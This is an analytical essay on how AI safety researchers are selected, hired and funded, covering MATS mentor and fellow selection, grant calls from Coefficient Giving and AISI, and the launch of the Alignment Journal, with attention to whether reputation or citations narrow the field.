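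Kidd also suggested that citations can help individual researchers get noticed by the experts who advise funders. He said that getting noticed can be hard, but that an easy way is to publish an excellent paper "with great citations" and get a strong reference from a top researcher. He said this in passing, but few people know the field's selection processes better.

### How MATS chooses mentors

For the second MATS programme, in 2022, Kidd mostly picked mentors whose writing had influenced him or who worked in the same offices as he did. He came to see this as an arbitrary way to influence the field, since the directions a young field emphasises early can shape it for years. He then set up a committee of the experts whom Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, consulted or would have consulted about its own grants. This helped MATS win funding. It also meant that anyone whose work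 those experts disliked risked losing both a place at MATS and a grant. Kidd told Haimes that Coefficient Giving now trusts the process and that MATS doesn't consult the funder about individual mentors.

The best-documented round of mentor selection at MATS is winter 2024–25. The 87 mentor applicants together wanted 223 fellows, and MATS expected to have 80 places. It listed about 100 possible advisors and invited 30, of whom 12 accepted. The advisors scored mentor applicants from 1 to 10, concentrating on their own research areas, and the typical applicant was scored by four advisors. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more. It also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisors had biases.

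| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Share accepted | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

The agency track includes agent foundations, research on cooperation between AI systems, and research on how AI systems could learn values. Interpretability researchers were 28% of the applicants but only 18% of the accepted mentors. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the gap, but MATS had said after the previous winter's programme that it planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". The accepted interpretability mentors took more fellows each than most other mentors, so 23% of the fellows still worked on interpretability.

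MATS seems to have held back interpretability because it was popular. The advisors were probably not hostile to it, since half of them worked on it. A programme that only wanted more citations would have had little reason to hold back a popular agenda, unless interpretability papers are cited less than others, and no published data show whether they are.

The rule for scores between 5 and 7 matters because averages favour work that nobody dislikes. Suppose four advisors each give an applicant 7, so the applicant gets in with an average of 7. Another applicant who gets 10, 10, 4 and 3 averages 6.75 and would miss the cut-off, even though two advisors think the work is outstanding. New agendas often divide opinion like this. The rule lets MATS admit the second applicant, but only if its staff think the agenda is worth adding. For neglected areas, MATS also paid special attention to specialists'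 scores, though only one of the 12 advisors worked on agent foundations.

Reputation also counted more directly. MATS had expected to settle the numbers before one person came forward, but accepted that person because they were very prominent in the field. It later published the names of ten of the 12 advisors. At least four of the ten have also been MATS mentors, and two run non-profits that employ safety researchers. MATS disregarded any scores that advisors gave themselves, but an advisor could still sincerely overrate work that resembles their own.

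The process has since grown. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to be mentors for summer 2026 and that 30 advisors reviewed them. MATS automatically accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40%. About half of its mentors came from the group in between. MATS chose returning mentors in that group by their past ratings. For new mentors, staff listed the agendas they thought deserved a boost and accepted people to cover them. Kidd compared this to placing perhaps 20 long-shot bets.

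Some critics think MATS has narrowed. In the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), one reader accused it of dropping almost all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment and replacing them with people who worked on easy, useless ones. Kidd acknowledged a growing shift from theoretical to empirical mentors. Another critic thought the shift happened because the companies that hire machine learning researchers have the most money and offer the most prestigious jobs. Kidd agreed that more mentors now care mainly about how well a fellow can carry out research, and he welcomed this.

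If the second critic is right, employer demand is moving the fellowship towards skills that capabilities teams also want, without citations playing any part. The winter 2024–25 figures can't confirm this, because they cover one round and don't show how the mix of mentors changed.

### How MATS chooses fellows

Mentors choose the fellows after a good deal of screening. According to MATS, applicants for winter 2027 had to take a reasoning test and name two references. Applicants for empirical research who passed the first stage could also have to take a research judgement test and a three-to-five-hour coding test. Mentors then ranked the applicants, often after interviews and further tests. In its advice to applicants, MATS says the strongest have a record of research or other relevant skill, credible references and a clear commitment to its mission. It accepts blog posts and open-source software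 as evidence of ability alongside publications, and doesn't mention citations.

MATS (2026), an analysis of application data dated May 2026, is much more detailed. It is unsigned and appears on a website other than MATS's own, so its figures deserve some caution. Its outline of the process largely matches MATS's official pages, but those pages lack the statistics needed to confirm its findings.

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out the weakest and scored the rest. Those applying for empirical research got a combined score of

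0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS counted an applicant's research score in full only if their experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for. It multiplied the score by 0.85 if the experience was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. Someone with 8 for research skills and 7 for each of the others would score 7.5 overall with directly relevant experience, but 5.9 with experience from a distant field. A physicist with a famous paper could lose out to a little-known researcher who had worked on the right problem. The mentors' agendas determine what counts as relevant, so if the choice of mentors is narrow, this rule makes the choice of fellows narrower too.

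Reviewers of two earlier cohorts had scored each applicant's publication record. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, this score was the best predictor of which fellows would publish after the programme, as one would expect, since people who have published before are likely to do so again. In the overall analysis, the score is described as the most consistent signal across cohorts, but only those two cohorts had it. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found no feature that consistently predicted how mentors would rate their fellows.

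A publication record also differs from a citation count. It shows what someone has written, with whom and on what subject, and a reviewer can judge it on the day a paper appears. Two applicants who have each written two solid papers have similar records, even if one has 200 citations and the other has 2. A reviewer might look up the citations and be impressed, but the published criteria don't require it.

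Citations would also come too late to be much use. Only 12 of the 87 fellows in the ninth cohort had a recorded publication about six months after the programme, and the cohort averaged 2.2 citations per person.

Judging people by their publications can still affect what they work on, because some agendas produce papers faster than others. MATS found that fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme saw their publication record and funding as the biggest remaining obstacles to a career in the field. One mentor has pointed out that fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can easily assess, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. For his latest cohort, he looked for people who would be content to spend the whole programme thinking, without feeling they had to produce anything. This is risky for fellows, because their next employer may want to see a paper.

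According to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors put 19.6% of applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation on their ranked lists, compared with 7.2% of those without one. The gap was smaller for references from academics in AI or machine learning, at 11.3% against 7.1%. Most of the gap for safety organisation references probably comes from other differences between applicants, because people who have already worked at a safety organisation also tend to have more relevant experience. Among applicants who reached the last stage for empirical research, having a reference from a safety organisation did little to distinguish those whom mentors ranked from those they didn't.

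It is also doubtful that these references identify better researchers. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows from the previous cohort. Those with a reference from a safety organisation got slightly better ratings from their mentors, 7.65 out of 10 against 7.31. But in the 59 cases with full data, knowing about the reference added nothing to predictions based on the reviewers' scores. (The study could only include people MATS had admitted, and a reference might be better at identifying the weak applicants it turned away.)

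Shared opinions may narrow the field in a way that citations wouldn't. The MATS application form asked people to rank risks from AI, and MATS compared their answers with a reference ranking. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who agreed most with the reference ranking, and 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least. Most of the difference arose before mentors saw the applications.

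A programme that exists to prevent catastrophes has good reason to want people who have thought about which ones are likely. Agreement may also just reflect experience in the field. But because this question rewards agreement, someone with an original view of the risks would score badly, as would someone who knew nothing about them.

These selection processes are all fairly inaccurate. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, everything known from their applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Results on a coding test that MATS had used for several years predicted who got in but not how well they did. If selectors can't reliably tell who will do good work, their preferences for certain topics or kinds of people could easily decide close cases.

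### What employers look for

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about how safety organisations recruit. Many talented beginners want to join the field, but few senior people have time to supervise them. Organisations therefore try to hire people who need little help, and a bad hire does them a lot of harm. They give the most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know, and find this more informative than qualifications, interviews or even publications.

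An ordinary academic reference is not very persuasive because, one interviewee said, professors all describe their students as brilliant. A reference is more persuasive when it comes from a safety researcher who has supervised 20 fellows and calls the candidate the best of them. Some employers wanted fellowships to end with a standard evaluation of each fellow's research judgement, speed, communication and independence, and some wanted four-week work trials.

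These are one interviewer's impressions, not counts, and MATS chose which organisations to approach. MATS also has an interest in the result, since it promotes itself partly by offering fellows mentors who can recommend them. Still, its former fellows say something similar. In a 2025 survey, 32 told MATS that the programme had helped by improving their skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 by giving them a reference from their mentor. Successful fellows were probably more likely to reply.

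Employers mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an established agenda. That favours the large agendas, which already have methods to build on and senior people to write references. Most of the technical organisations expected this to change within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments and people who can start new lines of research become more valuable. If they are right, employers may start rewarding the unusual work they now find hard to place. However, the employers are predicting their own future preferences and have not committed to hiring this way.

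Job advertisements from the leading AI companies also put research skill ahead of published work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes a good candidate as having significant engineering experience and some experience of contributing to AI research, and lists published papers only as a bonus. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* calls for a strong research record, which candidates can show through publications, open-source projects or important work inside a company. The qualifications in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* don't include publications but do include success in programming or mathematics competitions.

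Google DeepMind's publication requirements vary by job. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026) requires at least one publication in a machine learning conference or journal, and a paper with no citations would count. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) does not list publications among its minimum or preferred qualifications.

None of these requirements mentions citations. Five advertisements are a small sample, though, and they only set out who may apply. A manager choosing among 300 eligible applicants may well look at their Google Scholar profiles. The advertisements are better evidence of which skills employers want. Most of the employers prefer applicants with experience of training large models, often with reinforcement learning, which would also help a safety researcher move to a capabilities team later.

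There is little sign that many fellows have moved to capabilities work. In 2024, MATS surveyed people who had completed its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment or control, and one person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. But fewer than half of those eligible replied, and anyone who had left for a capabilities team might have been reluctant to tell a safety programme. Respondents also classified their own work, and someone who trains a commercial chatbot on human feedback could fairly call that alignment. By November 2026, MATS reported that 75% of those who had finished before 2026 worked in alignment, transparency or security, but it didn't say what the other quarter were doing.

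### Whether reputation narrows research more than citations

Citations come from thousands of researchers, many of whom don't care what the safety community thinks. A research agenda that the community's leading members dislike can still collect citations if people elsewhere find it useful. References for jobs and fellowships come from far fewer people, who often know one another and may share the same mistakes. Transformer argues that this closeness lets a handful of ideas dominate the field's priorities and makes it easy to mistake groupthink for truth.

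Living far from the Bay Area also makes it harder to earn a reputation, though researchers can still collect citations without knowing anyone there. Kidd told Haimes that anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job should move to the Bay Area, where people share knowledge and opinions they would never publish. Haimes, who lives in Colorado, objected that this shuts out committed people who can't or don't want to move. Kidd recommended short visits and remote programmes, but agreed that they don't bring the same benefits.

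On the other hand, a small group can choose to support work that most of its members doubt, as MATS does with its rule for scores between 5 and 7. Citation counts make no such allowance for variety. As in university hiring, a referee can also recommend uncited work, which gives a new agenda a chance years before citations could.

MATS mentors cover a different mix of topics from the safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. Interpretability accounts for 28% of the safety papers in the 2026 classification of those conferences, but 18% of MATS mentors in winter 2024–25. Scalable oversight and control together make up about 7% of the papers, while the oversight and control track had 29% of the mentors. Agent foundations makes up 1% of the papers, while the broader agency track had 16% of the mentors. The MATS and conference categories don't match exactly, and conference reviewers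 don't select papers by their citations. But the differences are too large to come from the labels alone, and they suggest that selection by reputation can support agendas that conferences mostly miss.

However, MATS had no separate track for adversarial robustness, which makes up 13% of the conference papers. Each system supports something that the other neglects, so the field is probably more varied than it would be if everyone had to succeed in the same system. The two systems would protect that variety less if universities began to rely on references from the safety community, or if fellowships began to count citations.

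People MATS rejects can also continue elsewhere. Kidd estimated that 100 to 150 of the mentors it turns away are good enough to take fellows, and he passes their names to other programmes. This reduces the harm from any one committee's mistakes, as long as the other programmes don't consult the same advisors.

Reputation may itself depend partly on citations. An advisor who gives a prospective mentor 8 out of 10 might have read the person's papers closely, or might just know that they are widely cited. MATS could check this by comparing the advisors' scores it already has with applicants' citation counts at the time. If the two were closely related even among applicants whose papers independent readers judged equally good, citations would be influencing the field through advisors who didn't intend to consider them.

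## Grants for AI safety research

Four recent calls for AI safety research proposals don't mention citations, although applicants to one are asked for a link that may lead to their citation counts. Funders' views about which problems matter seem to influence what they support more than citations do. One funder provides most of the philanthropic money, so its staff could almost single-handedly keep a slow-growing topic going, but their preferences could also narrow the field.

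### One large funder

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In the 2026 classification of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 120 safety papers credited it in their acknowledgements. Only 10 credited the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, and 8 credited the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI.

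Those 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers checked, so most authors at these conferences seem to work without Coefficient's money. The true share of papers it supports is probably higher, because authors on a Coefficient-funded fellowship may thank only the fellowship.

Funding amounts show Coefficient's dominance more clearly. The table gives estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, for eight of the funders it covers.

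| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
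| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

Coefficient gave about 74% of the 2025 total in this table, but its expected share for 2026 is 56%. These figures are rough because they include funding for more than research, and they include some money twice when it passes through more than one funder.

### What applicants have to show

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project the same year with a coalition of companies, charities and other governments. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals in 2026 for grants that could exceed $5 million. The Challenge Fund, a government scheme smaller than the Alignment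 Project, offers up to £200,000 per project, according to AISI's *Grants*.

| Call | Evidence about the applicant | Provision for new or neglected work |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | No publication requirement | Welcomes newcomers, but has a high bar for entirely new agendas |
| Alignment Project | Profile link, five research outputs and a "track record" | Seeks more "diversity of ideas and approaches" |
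| Schmidt Sciences | "Relevant technical expertise" | Accepts questions not on its list if they serve its aims |
| Challenge Fund | No publication requirement in its public summary | Seeks research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" |

The Alignment Project is the only one of the four that asks for past work. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tells applicants to link to a profile on ORCID, Google Scholar or LinkedIn, and to list five relevant outputs, such as "publications, patents, preprints, products". An assessor who opens a Google Scholar profile will see the applicant's citation figures, even though no criterion refers to them. The five-output limit gives no advantage to people with long publication lists, and applicants can include uncited preprints. But they may well choose their five most cited papers.

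Citations are also a poor way for funders to judge the newcomers they want. AISI hopes to attract experts from other fields who may never have considered alignment. A mathematician's citations show how other mathematicians have used their work, but they are weak evidence of whether the mathematician would be good at safety research.

Funders' reasons for individual grants would be better evidence than their published criteria. The Long-Term Future Fund has explained some of its grants. For example, it gave $40,680 towards a Stanford master's student's tuition, partly because of his grades and experience in technical alignment. But few students have many citations, so this doesn't show how the fund would compare two established researchers.

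AISI's schemes are also a poor guide to how a general science agency would treat a safety proposal, because AISI funds only AI safety research. At a general agency, a proposal on agent foundations might compete with proposals from across computer science, and academics on the panel might judge it much as they judge job candidates. American researchers may have few chances to test this, since Transformer reports that federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research.

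### Favoured and neglected topics

Open Philanthropy divided its call into 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites and said it would have a high bar for another three. The favourites included tests of whether safeguards can control a misaligned model, and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. There are few conference papers on control or deception. Open Philanthropy also encouraged interpretability researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders because that approach was already the most widely studied.

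Open Philanthropy set a high bar for proposals in three areas: more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It advised applicants who were considering several areas to avoid these, and admitted that its list favoured subjects its evaluators already knew. Researchers with an unusual theoretical agenda could therefore struggle to get grants as well as citations. The high bar might be sensible if most such proposals are weak or hard to assess, but Open Philanthropy didn't give its reason in the call.

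Other funders are trying to change the mix of research too. AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups questions by academic discipline, ordered from most theoretical to most empirical, so that specialists can see where they might contribute. It says some areas have more detail because AISI and its collaborators have worked on them, not because they are more important. Schmidt Sciences says in the agenda for its call that most work on overseeing AI systems more capable than people has been theoretical, and that it wants to encourage experiments.

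The terms of a grant can also favour some topics. AISI's *How to apply* gives one year as the default length for an Alignment Project grant, with most lasting 6 to 24 months. AISI normally pays monthly, after the work is done, if researchers submit reports on agreed milestones. These terms suit an experiment with a predictable timetable much better than work on a theoretical problem that may yield nothing for two years. Wentworth's imaginary researcher Bob, who soon has small results to show, would probably meet such milestones more easily than Alice.

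The Challenge Fund only supports research that wouldn't otherwise happen. This should help neglected topics, since researchers on popular topics have more potential funders. However, a project on a popular topic can also qualify if nobody else will fund it.

### A database for donors

Riedel and Deibel released the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database in 2020, partly to help donors assess organisations by their research output. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly. The database listed about 360 papers from 2016 onwards by 17 organisations interested in safety, and some 570 other items, including blog posts and older work. It also gave citation counts from Google Scholar. Riedel and Deibel split the credit for a joint paper equally among the organisations that contributed to it.

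Citation totals varied so much between organisations that Riedel and Deibel had to add magnified charts to make the smaller totals readable. They warned that counting papers or citations had "massive" drawbacks as a measure of research output, arguing that citations show at best how much people discuss a paper, and that a much-discussed paper, like a popular topic on Twitter, isn't necessarily important.

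Their rankings also depended heavily on what they counted as safety research. A machine learning researcher commented that the database included AugMix, a 2019 paper on making image classifiers more robust, but left out another 2019 paper by the same lead author. The missing paper had four times as many citations and would have ranked first that year. The commenter attributed the difference mainly to AugMix's co-authors at DeepMind, one of the 17 organisations, and worried that this would particularly disadvantage junior PhD students, who often lack such a connection.

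Riedel replied that both papers were borderline and would probably be dropped at the next review, because researchers would have written them even without concern about transformative AI. This rule is most likely to exclude papers that interest people outside safety, and these are often the most cited. A donor who used a looser definition and compared organisations by citations would favour those whose work was useful to outsiders.

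The commenter suggested including early papers that had opened up productive lines of safety research. Riedel liked the idea but couldn't judge which papers had done so, and didn't think a citation count would be enough to tell. Riedel and Deibel would have needed to know whether other papers on transformative AI safety had cited the work, which a Google Scholar total doesn't show. Following the citations would have taken time and technical knowledge that they didn't have for a side project.

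Even counts of papers could have misled donors. The 17 organisations produced 73 technical papers in 2019 but only 50 in 2020, and Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall. When they included blog posts and other web content, the total rose from 125 in 2019 to 161 in 2020, though their coverage of such work was patchy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had stopped publishing its research by default, so donors could learn little about its current work from its recent papers.

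Riedel and Deibel invited readers to tell them if the database had informed a donation, but the comments give no sign that it did. One reader thanked them for lists of papers that the reader would otherwise have missed. The *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarises safety research, recommended their analysis for getting a sense of the people and organisations in the field. The database seems to have been more useful for finding research than for judging it, like the Science Citation Index in its early years.

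### What a dominant funder can do

Kitcher suggested that the head of a laboratory could rescue a neglected method by moving a whole group to it at once. A large funder can do something similar. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is more than the other seven funders in the table gave in total in 2025. Researchers there could work on an unfashionable problem for years, with plenty of colleagues, even if their early papers were rarely cited.

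A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This may help research that divides opinion, because an applicant needs to convince only two people rather than get a high average score from a committee. The process also gives their tastes more weight. Twelve days after first discussing the idea, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Coefficient doesn't say how much the medal mattered, but prestige from another field can help someone who has no citations in safety.

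One grantmaker's interests can make a big difference to which research gets done. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a post recruiting for Coefficient's technical safety team, says that new grantmakers who want to prioritise an area have a good chance of making "a lot of work happen" there. That could protect a small agenda if Coefficient hires someone who believes in it. But its hires may already know the established agendas best. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page for prospective fellows on the team, lists co-authorship of relevant papers and participation in safety mentorship programmes among the desired backgrounds.

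Coefficient's staff also increasingly identify gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post by one of its grantmakers. They closed the open call for technical proposals to make time for this. Recruiting founders lets staff create organisations for neglected problems that no applicant has proposed to work on, but researchers have lost one way to propose agendas the staff haven't thought of.

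Open Philanthropy's earlier grants show that a funder's spending can differ widely from the mix of published research. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million of technical safety grants in 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks. Grants for everything else had fallen by about 80% since 2022, which implies a drop from about $45 million to $9 million. Dangerous-capability evaluations make up only about 2% of safety papers at the main conferences, so Open Philanthropy evidently wasn't following the conferences' priorities. However, evaluations and benchmarks are a broader category than dangerous-capability evaluations, and the analysis relied mostly on the grants' names.

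Preference may not be the main reason other grants fell. Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of staff had held back grantmaking and that the team had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

A funder can also support capabilities research without meaning to. One critic pointed out that Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, and that at least two grants went to professors who were developing such agents. Better benchmarks can show how dangerous agents have become, but developers can also use them to make their agents more capable.

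Some researchers blame funders for making the field too narrow. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reports that Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks attributed the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun complained in 2026 that job and funding incentives worked against ambitious research. One commenter thought the community was already too credulous about ambitious new ideas, and that interpretability had probably done harm by taking people away from other work. Critics of the field's concentration therefore disagree about which topics deserve more money.

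More funders would help only if they made different choices. The coalition behind the Alignment Project includes Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each member may score applications by its own criteria. Lightcone Commons, a new platform, lets funders rely on separate evaluators and share the cost of grants. But Moskovitz, whose money supports Coefficient, is among the platform's first donors, and the Coefficient grantmaker said that many organisations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round had already received Coefficient grants. Counting funders therefore overstates how independent the sources of money are.

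Coefficient's preferences probably influence safety non-profits more than citations do. Its large grants can protect topics, but mostly those its staff value. If a funder provides three-quarters of the money and spends two-thirds of its share on one agenda, that agenda gets half of all funding even if nobody else supports it.

### Data that would distinguish protection from concentration

Lists of successful grants can't show whether a funder protects slow-growing topics, because they leave out rejected proposals. Suppose a funder accepts 14 of 80 proposals on fast-growing topics and 6 of 20 on slow-growing ones. It accepted 17.5% of the fast-growing group and 30% of the slow-growing group, so its grants were more varied than the applications. A list of the grants would show only that 70% went to fast-growing topics, which looks like concentration.

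Acceptance rates could still mislead if proposals in one group were better, or if people with unusual ideas didn't apply. Reviewers' scores would help with the first problem. Combined with applicants' citation counts, they could also show whether well-cited applicants won grants more often than others with equal scores, but not whether citations had influenced the scores.

Staff changes would offer another test. If a topic lost funding whenever the grantmaker who favoured it left, while its citations and the quality of its proposals stayed the same, personal preference would be the likely cause. Following the rejected applicants would then show how much this mattered. The harm would be limited if they got money elsewhere and continued their research, but if most of them moved to a topic the funder preferred, its choices would be narrowing the field even if nobody had looked at a citation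 count.

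## The Alignment Journal and other ways to give credit

Funders can pay for research on an unpopular topic, but hiring committees want to see publications they recognise. The Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal announced in 2026, is meant to provide such publications for theoretical work on alignment. It could help researchers whose work doesn't suit machine learning conferences, though it probably won't bring them many more citations. Evaluators could also compare papers' citation counts within narrower topics, or restrict their use of metrics in general. There is little evidence that either approach has changed who gets hired or what they study.

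### What the journal will publish

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are setting up the Alignment Journal as its managing editors. Riedel also helped create the safety-paper database that came with strong warnings against counting citations. The organisers think machine learning conferences favour short-term capabilities too heavily over conceptual understanding. They also say that workshop papers do little for careers, and that only the most popular work on online forums gets thorough expert review.

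Conferences accept plenty of safety papers, so the complaint is about which kinds they accept. Very few are on agent foundations, for example, but that could be because reviewers reject such papers or because few people submit them.

According to *The Alignment Journal*, a September 2026 post on the journal's editors and scope, a submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Examples include theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments. The editors also want negative results, such as impossibility proofs and explanations of why an attempt to formalise an idea failed. They will reject the following without review:

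- papers that introduce a benchmark or dataset
- evaluations of what models can do, unless they include a theoretical or conceptual advance
- training techniques without a principled basis that authors judge mainly by performance
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- interpretability findings with no formal claim about what such findings can establish

Many of the safety papers at the main conferences would probably fail these tests, so the journal will reward different work. But it won't help every neglected subject. Conferences publish few dangerous-capability evaluations, and most of those evaluations would fail the tests too. The editors are also unlikely for now to review work on ethics and the effects of AI on society, which includes most research on racial harm.

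Concern about status has already influenced the journal's scope. When a reader asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, an organiser replied that being seen as even slightly soft could hurt a new journal. The scope now includes moral philosophy, but a researcher with an unclear idea about an important question may still have to publish it on a forum.

### Payment, summaries and awards

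The journal pays its reviewers. Under the organisers' first proposal, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, and double that for an excellent review. They would get another $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn

$100 + (20 × $20) + $100 = $600

The organisers expected to spend about $3,000 per paper and to change the rates if they had bad effects. Payment could help small agendas by giving the few people who understand them a reason to review promptly. It also gives editors on a budget a reason to prefer short papers. The organisers consider that preference reasonable, but it could be a drawback for a theory journal, where an argument may need 50 pages.

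One reviewer also writes a public summary of each accepted paper, covering its strengths, its weaknesses, its relation to earlier work and who would benefit from reading it. The organisers tried this with the proceedings of a 2025 conference and found little conflict between authors and reviewers. In one summary, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann warned that a decision theory paper relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find its proofs anticlimactic. He still recommended it to people interested in how to evaluate decision theories. A committee of machine learning professors could learn much more from this summary than from the paper's citation count.

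However, reviewers in that trial were told to avoid overall verdicts, so a committee couldn't use two summaries to decide which paper was better. Authors can also withdraw a paper if they can't agree on the wording, which may make reviewers more polite. The organisers want to set a fairly modest standard for acceptance and mark the best work with awards, such as a paper of the year. They recognise that editors would then allocate most of the prestige, through a process that is less transparent and harder to appeal than ordinary review.

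Each paper will have a permanent identifier, and the journal will have a standard serial number, so that universities and databases can recognise them. This should help researchers under the many promotion rules that count publications. It may not immediately satisfy rules that require a journal to be in a recognised index, because databases such as Scopus choose which journals to cover. Publication will also add little to a researcher's Google Scholar citation count, because Google Scholar already counts citations to preprints and the journal normally requires authors to post one before submitting.

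Authors can't publish the same paper in the Alignment Journal and at a conference, though they may submit a substantially expanded version of a conference paper to the journal. A PhD student whose paper could get into NeurIPS would take a considerable risk by choosing a new journal instead. Researchers have much less to lose if conferences would reject their papers anyway.

### The first submissions

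The editors of the Alignment Journal began by inviting a few authors to submit. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that submissions were open to everyone. At that point the journal's website listed four manuscripts under review and no published papers. Two manuscripts had no reviewers yet, one had one of the two it needed, and the other had two of three. The organisers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, which will require finding reviewers quickly.

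The submissions fit the journal's aims. One gives the conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if no reviewer is aligned. Another examines when training an AI on an imperfect version of human values leads to catastrophe. The third extends a theorem about agents' knowledge of their environment, and the last reviews the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The paper on AI reviewers could be useful to researchers working on AI control, so the journal may support theoretical work on some of the small experimental agendas.

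### Earlier arguments about a journal

Safety researchers debated a similar proposal on the Alignment Forum about five years earlier. Its proposer wanted a Journal of AI Alignment because some important papers didn't fit machine learning venues, and their authors struggled to get detailed feedback. He didn't expect the journal to create pressure to publish, as long as jobs and funding didn't depend on publishing in it. The Alignment Journal's organisers have given up that safeguard. They want its papers to count in academic careers and to show funders which research is best.

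Critics of the earlier proposal mostly worried about prestige. One said a journal exists mainly to certify quality, so a new one with little prestige would achieve little. Another had heard safety researchers dismiss papers for appearing in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. A third thought a separate journal could isolate safety researchers from the rest of AI and make their academic careers harder.

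The first critic accepted that conferences pushed researchers towards more conventional work, but thought the trade-off was worthwhile while conferences were becoming friendlier to safety. The critic expected a journal to make sense within about three years if conferences were rejecting many great papers or enough safety researchers had become professors at leading universities. The second condition now looks easier to meet, since the journal's eight senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, who should give it more credibility than it would have had in 2021. Nobody seems to have counted the good safety papers that conferences reject.

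Another critic pointed out that many safety researchers had chosen their subjects partly because academics neglected them. If a journal made those subjects prestigious, these researchers and their funders would tend to move to something else. Academics might take over the work, so this wouldn't necessarily be a loss.

In 2017, Wei Dai, who proposed the updateless decision theory that some agent foundations researchers study, argued that the community should reward academic publishing only when it led to good results that wouldn't otherwise have happened. But it is easier to count papers and citations than to identify those results. He argued that academia's bad incentives were unintended, and that many people who later noticed the problems had been unable to fix them. He thought that if safety researchers couldn't find a foolproof way to reward only useful publishing, they should not reward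 publishing at all.

Someone replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would be safe as long as the people who led and funded it cared more about its goal than about citations. Dai answered that funders might find it hard to judge progress without peer-reviewed papers and citations, and so might move their money towards academics. The recent calls for proposals from safety funders don't mention citations, which is some evidence against his prediction. But a respected alignment journal would give funders something new and convenient to count.

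Dai also doubted that any institution could have perfect incentives. He thought the best one could hope for was that different institutions would have different faults, so they wouldn't all neglect the same problems. By this standard, the Alignment Journal would be useful if it accepted good work that the conferences miss, even if it were no better than them overall. Its scope makes it likely to accept such work.

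### Why publication may not bring citations

The journal can give a slow-growing topic a recognised place to publish, but other researchers still have to cite the papers. If it attracted new authors, they would add citations to earlier papers, but citations would stay higher only if the topic kept growing or people outside it began citing its papers. The reviewers' summaries might help mathematicians and economists find relevant work, but the journal is too new for anyone to know whether they do.

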